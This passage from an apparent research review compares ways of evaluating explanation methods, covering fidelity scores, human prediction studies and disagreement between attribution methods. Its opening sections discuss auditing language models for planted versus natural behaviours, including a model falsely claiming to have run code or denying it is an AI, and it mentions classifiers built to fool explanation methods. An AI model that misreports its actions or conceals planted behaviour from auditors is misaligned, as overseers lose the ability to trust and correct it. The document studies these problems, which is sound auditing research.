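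Two larger models trained on the observer's data scored only 0.684 and 0.647, which the researchers take as evidence that the observer benefits from sharing the model's internals. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because both models also scored well below the outside model that had no such training, so they may just have learned badly from the data. On the more naturally occurring cases, in which the model falsely claimed to have run code or denied being an AI, the observer did about as well as the best existing method.

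### What would settle the matter

So far, tests on planted and unplanted behaviour have differed in the models, the tasks and the help available to investigators. A decisive experiment would vary only whether the behaviour was planted. Researchers could take a mistake that CHIVE has found, such as Gemma's misreading of parameter names, and train it into a similar model that doesn't make it. They would need to use several training methods, since Szablewski and colleagues found that one method doesn't represent the others, and to match how often the original model makes the mistake. They could then use Wang, Bau and Wallace's checks to confirm that each trained model makes the mistake only under the intended conditions, otherwise works normally, and shows no obvious traces of its training.

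The same predictor would judge the same edits for the original and the copies, with and without each tool. If the tools helped only with the copies, success on planted biases would be a poor predictor of success on natural ones. If they helped with neither, the task would probably explain the difference between CHIVE and the auditing games.

An audit of an ordinary model would also test discovery. CHIVE would first compile a list of the model's odd behaviours and the prompt edits that change them. Agents with and without the tools would then try to find as many of these behaviours as possible, with the same budget and no hint of what was on the list.

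## Do the four tests agree about which explanations are good?

Few people who choose an explanation method can train dozens of models with planted biases or recruit hundreds of volunteers. Most can compute a deletion curve, which needs only the network and some inputs, and pick the method with the best score. In doing so, they assume that this method would also have scored best on the tests they didn't run.

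### Fidelity scores and what people can predict

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, tested this assumption for six attribution methods and three image classifiers. One classifier told huskies from wolves by the background, so its maps should reveal that bias. Another told two plant families apart by their leaves, which most people can't do, so its maps should teach people how. The third was an ordinary ResNet-50 that often confused red foxes with kit foxes, so its maps should help people anticipate its mistakes.

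Participants recruited online studied five pictures with the classifier's answers and, in most groups, a map for each picture. They then predicted the classifier's answers for seven new pictures, shown without maps because maps might have given the answers away. Each person completed this routine three times. One group saw no maps. Another saw control maps, which mark whatever stands out in a picture and don't use the classifier. Unlike in Hase and Bansal's experiment, practice could not favour the maps, because each person belonged to only one group. Of the 1,150 participants, 723 passed the checks of attention and understanding, leaving about 30 per group.

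The measure of usefulness, *utility*, compares the groups over the three rounds:

utility = (accuracy of people who studied with maps) / (accuracy of people who studied without maps)

On huskies and wolves, people averaged 61.6% without maps and 82.5% with GradCAM, which gives a utility of 1.34. An asterisk marks the scores that were clearly better than no map:

| Map | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
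|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 1.06 | 1.13* | 1.00 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.15 | 1.11* | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20* | 1.13* | 0.93 |
| GradCAM | 1.34* | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22* | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Gradient times input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Control | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

Deletion scores predicted these results poorly. They didn't help explain why maps helped on two tasks but not on the third, and on the two tasks where maps helped, some of the least useful methods had deletion scores among the best. Insertion scores and μFidelity were no better as predictors. μFidelity correlates attributions with measured drops in output, much as Sensitivity-n does.

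With only six methods per task, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.8 to be distinguishable from chance, so the experiment is good evidence against a strong link between fidelity and usefulness but could easily have missed a moderate one. Usefulness on one task didn't predict usefulness on another either. The plain gradient tied for last on the husky-and-wolf task and for first on the leaf task, and the rank correlation between the two tasks is about −0.1. Colin and colleagues suggest that the gradient's fine, speckled maps suit leaf veins, while GradCAM's coarse patches suit a snowy background. Deletion scores don't measure which kind of map a person will find easier to read.

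Another explanation they suggest for the fox results is that a map shows only where the evidence is, so someone who learns that the ears matter still doesn't know which ear shape means "kit fox". To test this, they measured how similar the highlighted regions of the two classes looked, and proposed that maps stop helping above a certain similarity. Their numbers fit the idea imperfectly, because integrated gradients maps helped on leaves even though their similarity was 0.411, higher than for any method on the foxes.

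### Newer comparisons

Colin and colleagues put the cost of testing one method on one task at about $50. Even so, much recent work replaces the people with a language model. *ConSim* (2025) does this for explanations made of concepts, and compares eleven scores for faithfulness and complexity with the language model's accuracy. Sun uses a trained model's accuracy to approximate usefulness to people, because earlier work found that the two are correlated. However, Sun's model still receives explanations when it makes its test predictions, so some of its gain could come from explanations that reveal the answer. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that a language model in this role can make its predictions without using the explanation. In that case, whether its accuracy agrees with fidelity scores would reveal little about whether the explanations help people.

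The automated scores agree more in some studies than in others. According to Sarpong and Commey, Tomsett and colleagues found that several popular faithfulness scores correlate weakly with each other, and that the method ranked first by one is often ranked last by another. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) introduces a fidelity score, computed by building a predictor from an explanation and testing it on new data. The paper uses this score to rank four explanation methods in 1,040 combinations of dataset, model and data split. These rankings had an average rank correlation of 0.45 with those from a score called faithfulness correlation and 0.43 with those from *infidelity*, the average squared error when the attributions are used to predict the effect of random changes to the input. With four methods, a correlation of 0.4 can mean that the winner on one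 test comes third on the other.

The most encouraging result comes from *DocXEval* (Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues, 2026), which applied 13 explanation methods and 17 scores to models that read documents. It found moderate to strong agreement among several of the faithfulness scores, but judged infidelity and one other score unreliable. It scored all the methods on the same units, whole words and patches of the page, and compared how different replacement values for removed input affected the model's performance before using them. Both steps remove differences unrelated to the quality of an explanation, which may be why the scores agreed better. Occlusion came out best overall, which is partly to be expected because many faithfulness scores also work by removing parts of the input.

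### Trusting what several methods agree on

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one explanation method on the same prediction, and 21 said that the methods often disagreed. This disagreement makes it harder for a user to avoid choosing a test by running several methods and believing whatever they have in common.

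The interviewees cared about which features came out on top, in what order and with what sign, so Krishna and colleagues turned these concerns into six measures. Two of them are

feature agreement = (features in both top-k lists) / k

rank agreement = (features at the same position in both top-k lists) / k

For the toy model f = max(a, b) + 0.5c and the input (1, 0.9, 1), gradient times input ranks a first and c second, while occlusion ranks c first and a second. For the top two features (k = 2), the two rankings have a feature agreement of 1 and a rank agreement of 0.

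Krishna and colleagues compared six explanation methods on tables, news articles and photographs. On the news articles, rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. On COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants, feature agreement was somewhat higher than most of the other measures, but they compared the top five of only seven features. Any two such lists share at least three features, and two random lists would have an average feature agreement of 0.71.

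On tabular data, the plain gradient agreed with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed with integrated gradients, but the first pair consistently disagreed with the second. Ancona and colleagues described this division between local and global attributions, which should differ because they measure different things. Other disagreements are harder to justify, such as the correlation of 0.001 between the pixel rankings from integrated gradients and SmoothGrad on photographs.

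Krishna and colleagues also showed pairs of conflicting explanations to about 25 researchers and practitioners and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or didn't know how to decide. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training the model so that explanation methods disagree less about it. Agreement between methods on such a model shows that the training worked, but not that the explanations are right.

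### Testing the tests

Researchers can check whether a score is consistent even when they don't know the true explanation and so can't check whether it is accurate. In *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI*, Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2023) test consistency by disturbing the input or the network's weights. If the disturbance is too small to change the predicted class, a good score should barely move and should rank the explanation methods in the same order. If it is large enough to change the prediction, the score should get worse. They average four measures of this behaviour into an overall mark from 0 to 1.

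On ImageNet photographs, pixel-flipping, an older relative of the deletion test, scored 0.70, and faithfulness correlation, from the same 2020 paper as μFidelity, scored 0.48. Under faithfulness correlation, only 33% to 34% of the explanation methods kept their rank after a tiny disturbance. Hedström and colleagues compared three methods, so shuffling the ranks at random would have kept about as many in place. These rankings are for single images, and averaging over many images would remove some of the noise.

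The second requirement is open to objection because an explanation method may describe a scrambled network correctly, in which case its fidelity score should stay high. Meeting the first requirement proves little, and Hedström and colleagues caution that a reliable score may not be valid. One score in the experiment measures only how spread out a map is, without running the network, yet its rankings were perfectly stable.

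Checking whether a test is valid requires a network for which the correct explanation is known. Zhang and colleagues built one by hand, AttributionLab, which counts coloured pixels. They ranked attribution methods by how well each found the pixels that mattered, then correlated this ranking with the rankings from three common tests. In a second version of the network, any colour outside the planned set produced unpredictable outputs, as unfamiliar inputs can in a trained network.

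| Effect of unfamiliar colours on the network | Insertion | Deletion | Sensitivity-n |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.81 |
| Unpredictable outputs | 0.02 | 0.47 | 0.65 |

In the second version, the insertion test's ranking of methods was almost unrelated to their true ranking, so a method could rank first on insertion without being any better at finding the pixels that mattered.

Sensitivity-n did best, but this network suits it unusually well. The class scores are counts of pixels, so one list of attributions can correctly predict the effect of removing any set of pixels. No list can do this when features substitute for one another, as a and b do in the toy model, so Sensitivity-n may score below 0.81 on trained networks.

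Miró-Nicolau and colleagues get closer to ordinary practice by training their models and then measuring how much each part of the input matters. One of their classifiers recognises silhouettes of artificial birds. They remove a part, such as the beak, and treat the resulting change in output as that part's true importance. The training data include birds with missing parts, so the removal doesn't create an unfamiliar input.

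Even when the true importance of each part of the picture was known, the ranking of methods depended on the score used. One score takes the smaller of the estimated and true importance for each part and adds these up. LIME came last of six methods on it, with 0.29 against 0.38 for the best. On a score for separating relevant places from random ones, LIME came first with 0.93, while integrated gradients got 0.51, about what guessing would give. LIME divided the picture into segments that separated the bird from the background, so it found the bird but not which parts of the bird were important.

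On tabular data, the plain gradient scored 0.98 out of 1, far higher than the other methods. But Miró-Nicolau and colleagues defined a feature's true importance for this data as the effect of lowering the feature's value by one hundredth of its range, which is almost exactly what a gradient measures. If they had set each feature to zero instead, the gradient would probably not have scored highest. A user with a different question can't assume that the same method will score highest.

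An explanation method that does well on honestly built models can still miss deliberate deception. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) showed in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* that people can build biased classifiers that look unbiased when explained with some methods.

### Different properties or faulty tests?

The tests may disagree because they measure different properties, in which case their results should differ. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, argue that the word "faithful" does not fully specify a test. A tester still has to decide what the explanation claims about the model, which comparisons bear on that claim, and how to combine the results.

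Two of the criteria they examine apply to an explanation that lists a set R of important features:

sufficiency = (output for the full input) − (output with only R kept)

comprehensiveness = (output for the full input) − (output with R removed)

A good explanation has a low sufficiency score and a high comprehensiveness score. Suppose the toy model computes a score for refusing a loan, where a is a recent bankruptcy, b is a low income and c is a large number of recent credit applications. Lenders in the United States must tell rejected applicants the principal reasons for the decision, and suppose the notice has room for one reason.

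If the model receives only the bankruptcy, the score falls by 0.5, and if it receives only the credit applications, the score falls by 1. The bankruptcy therefore ranks higher on sufficiency. Removing the bankruptcy lowers the score by 0.1 and removing the applications lowers it by 0.5, so the applications rank higher on comprehensiveness. Neither ranking is wrong, but an applicant who wants to know which single change would help most needs the one based on comprehensiveness. Shanklin and colleagues examined a procedure that a US bank had proposed for choosing such reasons, and found that the legal setting justified some of its choices but did not settle others.

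*Aligned explanations in neural networks* (Lobet and Chiaromonte, 2026) likewise calls its four criteria complementary, because an explanation can score high on some and low on others.

The other reading is that some tests don't measure what they are supposed to. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) describes Fake-CAM, a deliberately absurd map that can outscore leading methods on existing faithfulness scores. Such a map isn't a good explanation, whichever question we want answered. The near-zero correlation for insertion in AttributionLab also supports this reading, as do the circuits that score higher than others but match the full model's answers less often.

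The first reading also can't explain every gap between fidelity and usefulness, because the two families of tests overlap. Hong and Roth note that a person's or language model's ability to predict a model's behavior from an explanation can count as a special case of faithfulness. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) includes this ability among seven faithfulness metrics. Fidelity and usefulness should therefore show some relationship, unless readers fail to use the information in an explanation, as agents do in AuditBench's tool-to-agent gap.

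Noise can also imitate a difference in properties. If each test's reliability is the correlation between two runs of it, then

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one test × reliability of the other)

Two tests of exactly the same property would show a correlation of only 0.46 if their reliabilities were 0.3 and 0.7. The correlations of about 0.45 between fidelity scores could therefore mean either that the scores measure different properties or that they measure the same property unreliably. Researchers can't tell which until someone measures how repeatable each score is.

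Repeatable scores that disagree only when they answer different questions would support the first reading. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness can be used to check this. In a linear model with zero as the replacement value, the two scores add up to the same total for every R, so they must rank all explanations alike. If their disagreement vanishes in nearly linear networks and grows as features begin to substitute for one another, it reflects the network. Disagreement that remains in linear models, or between two tests of the same claim, would support the second reading. So would rankings that change when a tester alters something irrelevant to the question. The replacement value is sometimes irrelevant and sometimes part of the question, so the changes in ranking that Picard and colleagues found don't show which reading is right.

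To test usefulness, researchers could repeat the experiment by Colin and colleagues on networks whose relevant features they know, such as those that Zhou and colleagues forced to use a watermark. Some groups would study correct maps, others would study maps that highlight the wrong region, and every map would get a fidelity score. If people learned more from the correct maps but those maps didn't score higher, the scores would be flawed. If the correct maps did score higher but people still learned nothing from them, fidelity and usefulness would be different properties, and anyone who wanted a useful explanation would have to test for usefulness directly.
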